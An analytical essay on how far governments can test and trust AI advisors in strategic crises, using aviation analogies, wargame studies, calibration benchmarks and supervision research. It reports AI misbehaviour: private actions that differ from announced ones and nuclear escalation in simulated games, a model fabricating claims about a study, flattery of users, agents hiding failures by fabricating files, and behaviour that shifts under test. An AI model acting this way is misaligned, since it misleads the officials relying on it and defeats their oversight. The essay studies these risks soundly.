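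It is much harder to measure what the rival intends, or how it would react if the government mobilised too. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on this. Let a war that the country enters unprepared count as a loss of 100, a war it enters prepared as 60, and mobilisation itself as 5. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival plans to attack. If it doesn't, there is still a chance *r* that matching its mobilisation provokes a war. The expected losses are:

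Wait: 0.2 × 100 = 20

Match: 5 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × *r* × 60 = 17 + 48*r*

Matching is better only if *r* is below 6.25 percent. An advisor that put *r* at 3 percent would recommend mobilising, and one that put it at 10 percent would recommend waiting. A plausible argument could support either estimate. The calculation also leaves out the chance that matching deters an attack. Including it would favour mobilising but add another number just as hard to estimate.

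The government could specify a range for *r* in the advisor's domain, but it would have no instrument for checking whether the present crisis was inside that range.

### Too few cases and too little feedback

Testers could estimate *r* if they had enough similar crises to study. To show with 95 percent confidence that an advisor gives disastrous advice less than once in 100 cases, they would need about 300 cases in a row without such advice. Showing that the rate is below one in ten would still take 29 cases.

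Many countries have mobilised, but the cases differ in ways that probably matter. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914, and Germany declared war on it two days later. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its readiness against an Egyptian attack that didn't come. That October it held off full mobilisation until the day Egypt and Syria attacked. The leaders of 1914 had no nuclear weapons or satellites, and their plans depended on railway timetables. If testers sorted crises by just five such features, each with three possible values, they would need at least 243 crises to have one of each combination.

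Aviation engineers also have too few dangerous cases, so they simulate more. Testers of strategic advice can't rely on simulation because, as with war games, they have no good way to check a simulated rival against the real one.

Real crises also give poor feedback. When no attack came in the spring of 1973, the alert may have deterred Egypt, or Egypt may not have been about to attack anyway. Officials could not see what would have happened without the alert, so an advisor that had recommended it and one that had called it unnecessary could both have claimed success. Officials may even have drawn the wrong lesson for October from the quiet outcome, much as safe landings after airspeed failures reassured Airbus, Air France and their regulators before flight 447.

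### Goals without an answer key

More cases wouldn't settle what counts as good advice, because two ministers who agree on every fact about the rival could still need opposite advice if they weigh the outcomes differently. In the mobilisation example, suppose a minister thinks that entering a war unprepared would be only somewhat worse than entering it prepared, and rates the loss from an unprepared war at 80 instead of 100. Waiting then has an expected loss of 16 and matching at least 17, so waiting is better even if matching has no chance of provoking the rival.

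The leading test of AI models on foreign policy largely avoids this problem by measuring preferences. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025), a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested seven models from Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Alibaba. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers swapped the countries in each scenario to produce 66,473 questions. For each question, the models chose from two or three responses.

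Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models showed some bias by country, often recommending less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "ground truth", so their results don't show that any model was wrong. But a foreign ministry would still want to know if its advisor leans towards escalation, or if the advice changes with the name of the country. The alliance questions include a choice between building up strength against a rising power and leaving the job to others. Answers to them could show whether an advisor tends to favour matching a mobilisation, though not whether matching it is wise.

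The test is narrower than its number of questions suggests. The 400 scenarios produced an average of about 166 questions each, and a model that misreads a scenario may make the same mistake in most of its versions. The number of scenarios is therefore more relevant than the number of questions for judging how a model copes with unfamiliar situations. The models tested are also old by now, so their scores are better evidence that models differ than of how any current advisor would perform.

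Jensen and colleagues also cite earlier wargame research in which rewording a prompt without much changing its meaning led to inconsistent recommendations. EASA's guidance has a name for the property that is missing here. A model *f* is stable if small changes in its input produce only small changes in its output:

‖*x′* − *x*‖ < *δ* ⇒ ‖*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)‖ < *ε*

Here *x* and *x′* are two inputs, and *δ* and *ε* are limits that the engineers choose. For a collision-avoidance system, the distance between two inputs might be a few feet of altitude. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two political situations. The sentences "the rival has not mobilised" and "the rival has now mobilised" differ by only one letter. Two long reports that share few phrases may also describe the same events. Testers can still check stability roughly by asking experts to write several versions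 of a briefing that they agree are equivalent, then counting how often the recommendation changes.

### Opponents who adapt

Unlike the ice crystals that can block an airspeed probe, a rival government can learn how an AI advisor behaves and exploit it. If the rival discovers that the advisor treats a call-up of 50,000 troops as the start of an emergency, it can call up 49,000. This also makes it risky to publish the advisor's operating envelope. Airlines and pilots are safer when everyone knows an aircraft's limits, but a list of the situations in which a government's advisor is unreliable would help that government's enemies.

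The best recent evidence on how models deal with changing opponents comes from simulated nuclear crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games in which the models could build reputations and then act against them.

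Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and only that model knew it was an accident.

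| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of games in which it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins would all fall in the deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but the sample is small, and other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed.

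GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more than its results did. On Payne's scale, tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Its change under a deadline isn't necessarily a defect, since a human leader might also act differently with time running out. But testers would have found the change only if they had thought to vary the deadline. The mobilisation case has a built-in deadline, because the rival will be ready in ten days.

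Across all the games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most they did was reduce the level of violence. A government whose advisor behaved like this might never see a compromise among its recommendations, and might not notice that one was missing.

The games also tested how well the models could forecast an opponent who can change. Without deadlines, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's choice by an average of 85 points on the scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression. With deadlines, some forecasts failed badly. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited this record when it predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule raised to all-out war. In another game, Claude was close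 to winning on turn 11 of 12 and read GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike and won.

In a separate game, Gemini's output had even included a warning that the opponent's bluffs might hide a real strike, but the model still forecast only a threat. Months of accurate forecasts about a rival would therefore be weak evidence that the forecast will be right on the day the rival decides to change course, which is when a government most needs it.

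In Payne's experiment, models played the leaders on both sides of a game, with the goal of winning. A model advising a cautious cabinet might behave quite differently. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which makes the results harder to apply to real use. So the rates of nuclear use don't predict what an actual advisor would recommend. The experiment is better evidence that a model's record in one kind of crisis can be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

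### Narrower questions

A defender of AI advisors can accept all this and reply that most of what an advisor does is more limited. *Stop Saying "AI"* argues that criticisms of one military AI system often don't apply to another. Wood and colleagues discuss logistics separately from decision support, for instance. Even a single product can combine very different tasks. Palantir's MetaConstellation, as they describe it, uses image recognition to track vehicles and buildings, sends alerts when user-set conditions are met, and answers questions in ordinary language.

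Engineers can define a domain for image recognition fairly clearly. They can specify the type of vehicle, the image resolution, the cloud cover and the angle of the Sun, then test the system on pictures whose contents are known. They can define a similar domain for logistics using the number of trains, the capacity of bridges and the time needed to load a brigade. An enemy can still use decoys or blow up a bridge, but planners can add these possibilities to their tests. The question box has no comparable limits, because a user can ask it to count tanks and then ask what their presence means.

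Short-range forecasts are also easy to score. Suppose an advisor gives an 80 percent chance to each of 100 separate events, such as a rival moving a particular brigade by Friday. If its probabilities are accurate, about 80 of those events should happen, and the total should usually fall between 72 and 88. A total of 60 would be a clear sign that the advisor was overconfident. An intelligence agency could collect this many forecasts in months.

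The scores are less informative about rare events. If a certain kind of crisis leads to war once in 100 times, an advisor that always gives war a 1 percent chance will have an average squared error of about 0.01, far better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent. Yet it gives no more warning before the one crisis that leads to war than before the 99 that don't. Testers would have to check separately whether an advisor's forecasts rise before wars, and they would have few wars to check.

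This reply works for the parts of a decision that can be measured and scored. In the mobilisation case, a government could have good grounds to trust an advisor's estimate that it has four days to wait. It would have no such grounds for trusting the final recommendation, because that also depends on *r* and on how ministers value the outcomes. A long chain of well-tested estimates can make the final recommendation look well tested too. An advisor could reduce this risk by presenting the tested estimates separately and leaving ministers to combine them. EASA suggests that regulators ask developers what their system should not be used for, and a government could ask the same question before buying an AI advisor.

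### General ability instead of a fixed domain

Another reply is that fixed domains suit narrow systems, such as the networks in PYCASX, and that a model with broad knowledge may cope well with situations that nobody tested. Aviation relies on this ability in pilots, since examiners test them on a sample of emergencies and trust them to handle others.

Payne found that the models' assessments of their opponents were often perceptive and largely matched the opponents' behavior, although developers had presumably not trained the models for his game. Newer models are more capable. A government facing an unprecedented crisis might reasonably prefer a very able advisor with no written operating limits to a weaker one whose precise limits exclude the crisis.

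But high ability doesn't make it clear when to rely on the advisor. Claude had the best overall record of the three models, with eight wins in 12 games, but it won every game without a deadline and only a third of those with one. Examiners know from long experience which skills tend to go together in pilots, but they have much less experience with language models. Inferring one skill from another can fail even with pilots. The flight 447 crew's practice at 10,000 feet hadn't prepared them for a stall at 38,000. Rivals will also have access to more capable models, which may make them harder to predict.

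Testers could measure how far general ability replaces a fixed domain by withholding whole types of crisis from developers, such as all those with deadlines or all those at sea. They would then compare a model's performance on these with its performance on the types developers had used to improve it. If the gap stayed small over several generations of models, and over types of crisis chosen by outsiders, a fixed domain would matter much less. Payne's results for GPT-5.2 and Claude suggest the opposite, but they cover only one generation of models and seven scenarios.

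On the US Department of War's 30-day schedule, testers would also have to repeat their tests for each new model release or assume that the old results still hold.

### Human strategists have no tested limits either

Generals and diplomats advise on wars unlike any they have seen, and their judgement is as hard to test as an AI's because cases are few, feedback is poor and goals are disputed. No human advisor has ever been certified for a range of crises, so it seems unfair to reject an AI advisor for lacking that certification.

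This reply is a strong defence of using AI advisors. A government has to take advice from someone. If an AI advisor and the existing staff are both untested on mobilisations, the lack of tests alone is no reason to prefer the staff. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with experts shows that researchers can at least put both through the same exercise, although the more aggressive response isn't always a mistake.

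The reply gives less support to the autopilot comparison. Pilots can defend relying on an autopilot partly because engineers have tested its limits. If no one's strategic advice has tested limits, leaders who rely on an AI advisor are less like pilots than like leaders relying on fallible human advisors. That may be acceptable, but the reasons have to come from what makes human advice tolerable, such as disagreement among advisors and some knowledge of each one's record and interests.

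AI advisors could weaken one of these protections. If five advisors each give wrong advice 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. If the five are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20 percent of the time. Human advisors are far from independent too, since they read the same reports and may want to please the same leader. But a government can appoint people with different backgrounds, and it usually has some idea of who is likely to disagree. If several ministries use the same model, they may mistake one repeated opinion for independent confirmation. If rival governments use the same model, their advisors might misjudge each other's mobilisation in the same way.

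## Failure signals and handback for strategic AI advice

Leaders who take untested advice, from people or machines, need some way to tell when it has gone wrong. Pilots have a mode annunciator that shows what the autopilot is doing and an alarm that sounds when it disconnects. An AI advisor that stops working altogether is about as easy to notice as that alarm. It is much harder to notice that an advisor has changed, or is wrong, while it keeps producing fluent recommendations.

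### The hidden states of an AI advisor

Users of an AI advisor can also experience a form of mode confusion, because they can see only some of the states that change its output.

| State | How it can change the advice | What users can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Versions differ in ability, judgement and safeguards | The product's name, but not always which model answered |
| Instructions | Standing text from the developer or an agency can set priorities or rule out subjects | Little, unless they wrote the text |
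| Retrieved sources | The advisor may miss a document or give it too little weight | The sources it cites, but not those it failed to find |
| Inferences about the user | The advisor may adjust its emphasis to the user's apparent views | Stored notes about them in some products, but rarely how these affect an answer |

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. If one official asked Fable about a cyberattack and another asked Mythos the same question, they might therefore get different answers.

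When the earlier Fable 5 refused a question, an optional setting passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI measured 93 percent accuracy on graduate-level science questions with this setting on. The score fell to 56 percent when refusals were counted as failures, so the older model had supplied about 40 percent of the correct answers. Officials using such a system might not realize that some of their advice came from a second model.

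A model's accuracy also depends heavily on the sources it has to search. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) asked six leading models 41 questions about an invented archive of financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the documents they needed, they were right 83 to 89 percent of the time. When they had to search the whole archive, they were right 68 to 81 percent of the time. In both conditions they gave an answer, a confidence score and a list of files, so the form of the answer didn't reveal that the search had become harder.

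A government could put these states on a display, but the display would be less useful than an aircraft's annunciator. "HOLD" on a Boeing 777 has a defined effect, though the pilot of Asiana 214 didn't know it. Users can't tell from a new version number what will change. An agency could help by running 200 old briefings through both versions and showing users which recommendations changed.

Knowing more about a system may not make its users more careful, either. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested bad grammar. Some watched a video on how to use the assistant, while others also learned how it worked. The second group found it easier to use but left more errors in their letters. The paper's pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the effect needs confirming, but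 it's a reason to test such displays before relying on them.

### When the advisor disconnects

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with immediate effect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to stop foreign nationals from using the models and couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

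This was a sudden handback with a clear signal. But a foreign government in a dispute with Washington could lose its American AI advisor because of the dispute it wanted advice about. Similarly, the crew of flight 447 lost the autopilot and the airspeed readings at the same time because of ice.

The US military's break with Anthropic in March 2026 was closer to a planned handback. President Trump gave the armed forces six months to phase out Claude. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) described the model as already widely embedded in military and national security platforms. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping models takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that recertifying systems could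 take months. One contractor complained that xAI's rival model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

### Calibration

An advisor that can't detect its own mistakes could still give useful warning by stating how confident it is. Its confidence is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when it says it is 80 percent confident, and likewise for other figures.

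| Advisor | Stated confidence | Right answers | Average confidence minus accuracy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 | 0 points | 0.16 |
| B | 96% on 75 questions, 32% on 25 | 72 of 75, 8 of 25 | 0 points | 0.08 |
| C | 98% on all 100 | 80 | 18 points | 0.19 |

A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which 20 answers are wrong. With B, staff who checked only the 25 doubtful answers would find 17 of the 20 mistakes. C is as accurate as the others, but its confidence is misleading.

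### How well models know when they are wrong

Some models are good at stating how confident they should be in their answers on multiple-choice tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest average squared error in their stated confidence, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing with a constant stated confidence of 25 percent.

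The results are less encouraging when models produce their own answers. In Sánchez's study, GPT-5.6-sol closely resembled advisor C, with about 98 percent confidence and 82 percent accuracy. Fable 5 did better. When it had only the relevant documents, its most confident answers averaged 94.5 percent confidence and were right 94.8 percent of the time. Across all six models, 72 percent of the wrong answers in the full archive had a confidence of at least 80 percent. Sánchez's automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their wording, and a provisional rescoring lowered that share to about 50 percent. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but confident mistakes were common under either scoring.

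Judging people from what they write is closer to reading a rival's intentions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of this kind of judgment, found that the stated confidence of five out of six leading models either didn't predict whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure was better evidence of which model gave it than of whether the answer was correct.

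AI forecasting has improved quickly. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Nel that leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system also did slightly better than the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, many of which concern one-off events.

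Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market price they were given. A cabinet trying to predict a rival's actions next week often has no market price to start from.

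Part of the overconfidence probably comes from training. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that if developers reward a model only for being right, a confident error is penalized no more than a cautious guess. Accuracy can then rise while calibration gets worse. Some researchers have added a reward for accurate confidence.

Models may also contain better warnings than they display. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Similarly, the A330's computers on flight 447 detected the blocked probes, but the cockpit's message display didn't identify them. The paper's method reads the model's internal signal and adjusts the stated confidence to match. If it also works on strategic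 questions, it would improve an advisor's failure signals.

Staff could run an easier check by pasting a recommendation into a new session and asking the model to assess it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the user supplied the answer and up to 60 percent when it appeared as the model's own. Staff would preferably present the recommendation as a third party's work, since a model inclined to flatter might go easy on the user's own.

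### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer when the answer would be too unreliable. If a right answer gains *b*, a wrong one costs *c* and silence costs nothing, an advisor that is right with probability *p* should answer only if:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 90 percent. Advisor C always states 98 percent confidence, so it would answer every question. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, its net result would be 80 − 9 × 20 = −100, and its users would be better off without it.

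*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses but not refusals. In the autumn 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 got the highest share of questions right, 68 percent, but its net score implies that it got about 22 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nine, as above, Carbon would score about +18 per 100 questions and Fable about −130. A government that chose between them on accuracy alone would pick Fable, the worse advisor for decisions where mistakes do great harm.

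Knowing facts is only part of the problem. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench, a test that includes six reasons why a question may have no good answer. Most of them could apply to the question of whether to match a rival's mobilisation:

- The question leaves out something essential, such as how long the government's own mobilisation takes.
- Nobody knows the answer, perhaps because the rival's leaders haven't decided.
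- It rests on a false premise, such as an exercise that analysts have mistaken for a mobilisation.
- It depends on values, such as how bad a war would be compared with a concession.
- It is ambiguous, because "match" could mean the same number of troops or the same readiness.
- The answer has changed since the model's training.

An advisor that abstained whenever one of these applied would hardly ever advise on strategy. A more useful one would answer the parts it could and say what was missing from the rest. Training can make models less likely to do this. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites findings that training for helpfulness suppresses refusals even when a question has no answer, and that training for better reasoning weakens abstention.

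### Faults, confident errors and flattery

Outages, refusals, and messages that a database failed to load are detectable faults. Users can respond to them without judging the advice itself.

A confident error gives no such signal, but people can find it by checking the evidence. While Sánchez was preparing the study with help from Fable 5, the model produced accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about the paper and its design, with no obvious change in tone. Sánchez checked the files and challenged the model, which replied in part, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This was a single incident, but it illustrates why accurate figures in a briefing are weak evidence for the explanation next to them. Sánchez recommends linking each statement to a passage in a fixed file that a third party can check, because a model can also attach a citation to a false claim.

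Advice can also go wrong because training or instructions direct the model towards something other than what its user needs. Sycophancy, or flattery, is a common example. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than people judging the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted those models more. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude, by Sharma and others, which found that users gave good ratings to some conversations in which their beliefs, values or actions drifted further from reality.

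Some of these other aims come from the developer. During the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Whoever was right, users can plan around a known restriction, but not around an aim that nobody has disclosed or detected.

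Flattery resembles normal operation because no component has failed. The model is producing the kind of answer its training rewarded, and its sources may be genuine. Flattering advice errs towards what the user already believes, so the user has less reason to check it. By contrast, ice blocks a probe whatever the pilot believes, so the false reading may well look wrong. The crew of flight 447 noticed within 11 seconds.

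Suppose a minister's first view on yes-or-no questions is right 70 percent of the time, and an honest advisor is right 80 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. They are both right in 56 percent of cases and both wrong in 6 percent, so when they agree, the minister can be about 90 percent sure (56/62). If the advisor simply repeats the minister's view, they always agree, but the minister is still right only 70 percent of the time. A minister who thought this advisor was honest would still feel 90 percent sure.

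The honest advisor would disagree with the minister on 38 percent of questions, so staff should be suspicious of an advisor that hardly ever disagrees. They could also submit the same briefing twice, once for an official who favours mobilising and once for one who opposes it. If the recommendation changes with the official, the advisor is responding to something other than the evidence.

Concealment would be harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents hid failures from their users by substituting sources or fabricating files. They warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. An airspeed probe's readings, by contrast, don't depend on whether anyone is checking them. The tests show that such concealment is possible, but they didn't involve advice to governments, so they don't establish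 that it is common in strategic advice.

Experienced users seem to recognise the problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about failures by AI agents acting on their behalf. The users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice, which modestly supports showing officials real examples in training. However, the study measured opinions, not how many failures people caught.

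### The demands of supervising AI agents

Many people would deal with hidden failures by keeping a person in charge of checking. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this role is more demanding than most organisations admit. Users have to pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking accuracy and judging whether each step is safe. An agent generates plans, reasoning and messages faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

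Tired supervisors could also make later systems worse. If a developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, quick approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Supervisors would then be even less likely to check the advice carefully.

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues list include letting people decide whether to see the AI's answer and asking them at important moments what evidence would change their minds. An organisation can watch for warning signs, such as reviews that take no longer when the work gets harder. It can also assign the checking to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. They concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measures without checking any better.

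The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This reply is weaker for an AI advisor, which, like a search engine, returns something for the user to evaluate. But a one-page recommendation may summarise thousands of agent steps that no minister will see, and much of the work of supervising the agents then falls to the minister's staff.

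They agree that better tools are necessary but also warn that better explanations may not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. Their position paper draws largely on other people's studies, many of them of programmers, so its remedies still need testing on people who advise governments.

### Rebuilding an assessment in a crisis

Defenders of AI advisors can say that strategic decisions often allow much more time than pilots had. The crew of flight 447 had at most a minute and a half. In the mobilisation example, the government had four days, nearly 4,000 times as long. In October 1962, President Kennedy had six days between learning of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a naval blockade.

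The time condition from the cockpit applies here too, so the government has to notice the failure, rebuild its assessment and decide within those four days. Suppose a full assessment without the advisor takes 300 analyst-hours, ten analysts can each do ten useful hours a day, and ministers then need one day to question the assessment and decide.

| Situation | Days to notice | Days to rebuild | Days to decide | Total |
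|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, practised analysts | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Outage, analysts working at half speed | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Hidden error, practised analysts | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Hidden error, twice as many practised analysts | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

Only the first case fits into four days, and it takes all four. The figures are invented, and a rough assessment would take less time than a full one. But the figures show why the defenders' reply is stronger for outages than for hidden errors, since extra days don't help if nobody notices the error.

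A second AI advisor could rebuild the assessment faster. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of 44 minutes per benchmark task. If the assessment took 40 tasks of that length in sequence, the model would finish in about 29 hours. People would still have to check the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Even with a day for checking and another for ministers, the total would be about 3.2 days.

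An AI advisor may also adjust too slowly as a crisis develops, even when it is still working. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research in which models revised their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently when given new evidence. Staff could ask for a new forecast based on all the evidence and compare it with the revised one.

### A safe fallback state in a crisis

A government that distrusts its AI advice needs an equivalent of a pilot holding pitch and thrust, something it can safely do before it understands the problem.

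Delay is the obvious candidate, and in the mobilisation example it is fairly safe for four days. After that, it becomes a decision to risk being unprepared. The government can extend the safe period by speeding up its own mobilisation. If quiet preparations, such as servicing vehicles and checking railways, cut its mobilisation time from six days to five, it gains a day to think.

Governments can also use a hotline, such as the one Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis, to ask about a rival's troop movements and explain their own. This may lower the chance that a precaution provokes a war, but a rival that plans to attack has a strong reason to lie.

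Leaders can also agree on a standing policy before a crisis. The policy might be to put air defences on alert and recall some reservists, but keep brigades away from the border. Officials can then act without diagnosing what is wrong with the advisor. But a rival who learns the policy can exploit it, and a policy written for one crisis may not suit the next.

A fast enough rival removes most of these options. If it can prepare an attack in seven days instead of ten, the government has one day left to decide. At six days or less, the government has no time left, and any delay risks entering a war unprepared. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, too soon for any staff to rebuild an assessment. Leaders can still wait if their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, but the country must have built those forces years earlier.

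Defenders also point out a real difference from aviation, which is that a government can withdraw advice without immediate disaster. Flight 447 needed someone to fly it from the moment the autopilot disconnected, whereas a ministry that lost Fable 5 in June still had its staff and existing policies. The difference shrinks once someone acts on the advice. If a government has sent out troop trains, for example, it can recall them, but its rival has already seen them leave. A withdrawn recommendation may also keep shaping how ministers see the situation, as the suggested routes seem to have done for the pilots in the flight-planning experiment.

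### Comparing several advisors

Governments can consult several AI advisors and treat disagreement as a failure signal, much as the A330 compares its airspeed readings. This doesn't require any advisor to recognise its own mistake. Combining sources can also improve the advice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI system was less accurate than prediction markets, but that a combination of the two was more accurate than the markets alone.

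The less independent the advisors are, the less well the method works. In Sánchez's study, the six models came from six different companies but still tended to fail on the same questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47 percent were missed by four or more models, or 14 percent under the revised scoring. If each model had been wrong on a quarter of all the questions, independently of the others, the figure would have been about 5 percent. Part of the overlap arises because some questions are harder for every model, but shared errors are the same problem for a minister facing a hard question, whatever their cause.

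Disagreement between advisors is therefore more informative than agreement. If two advisors give opposite recommendations, at least one has made a mistake or they have weighed the outcomes differently, so staff know what to check. Six advisors who agree may all have missed the same document or, if they know what the minister wants to hear, may all be repeating it. Staff can reduce these risks by giving the advisors different sources and leaving the minister's view out of the question.

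## Human agency when analysis is delegated

An AI advisor's answer is more independent when the minister's question leaves out the minister's own view. But the minister then first sees the problem as the advisor has framed it. Some critics think this takes away leaders' agency even when the advice is good. Whether they are right depends on what agency means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

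### Four senses of agency

Formal authority is the right to make a decision under the law or an organisation's rules. Setting the goals means choosing what the decision should achieve. Understanding the reasons means being able to explain why one option beats the others and what would change that. A real ability to refuse means a person could reject the advice, bear the consequences, and have something else to act on.

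| Sense of agency | Captain using an autopilot | Minister relying on civil servants | Leader relying on an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Full | Full | Full |
| Setting the goals | The crew set the targets | The minister chooses, though officials influence what seems possible | The leader chooses, but often after reading the advisor's account of the situation |
| Understanding the reasons | Usually good, because the reasons for a climb or a turn come from the crew or air traffic control | Partial, but the minister can question the people who did the work | Partial, and the advisor's explanation may not match how it reached its answer |
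| Ability to refuse | A button disconnects the autopilot, and a trained pilot can fly without it | Possible at a political price, with other experts to ask | Depends on the time available and on whether staff can still do the analysis |

The captain does well on all four because the autopilot decides so little. A captain may not know how the computers calculate an elevator movement but can still say why the flight should climb to 35,000 feet. Mode confusion or a bad handback can take away that understanding, though usually not for long.

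The minister is a harder case for critics of AI advice. Few people think that ministers lose their agency by having a civil service, even though civil servants decide which facts reach the minister and which options look practical. Henry Kissinger complained in his memoirs that officials would offer a president nuclear war, surrender or the present policy, which left only one real choice.

A leader with an AI advisor could keep formal authority but lose the other parts of human agency. In the mobilisation example, a prime minister might sign the order in pursuit of a goal that the advisor suggested. The order might rest on an estimate that nobody in the room can explain, and there might be no analysts who could produce another one.

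### The argument that leaders forfeit their agency

Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT, has a broad version of this worry. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Schrage argues that every decision people delegate to an AI agent transfers a little of their agency along with the work. A narrower argument applies to leaders:

1. Whoever frames the options shapes the choice.
2. A leader who delegates the analysis cannot check the framing.
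3. Refusing the advice is costly when rivals move fast.
4. So the leader's authority becomes nominal.

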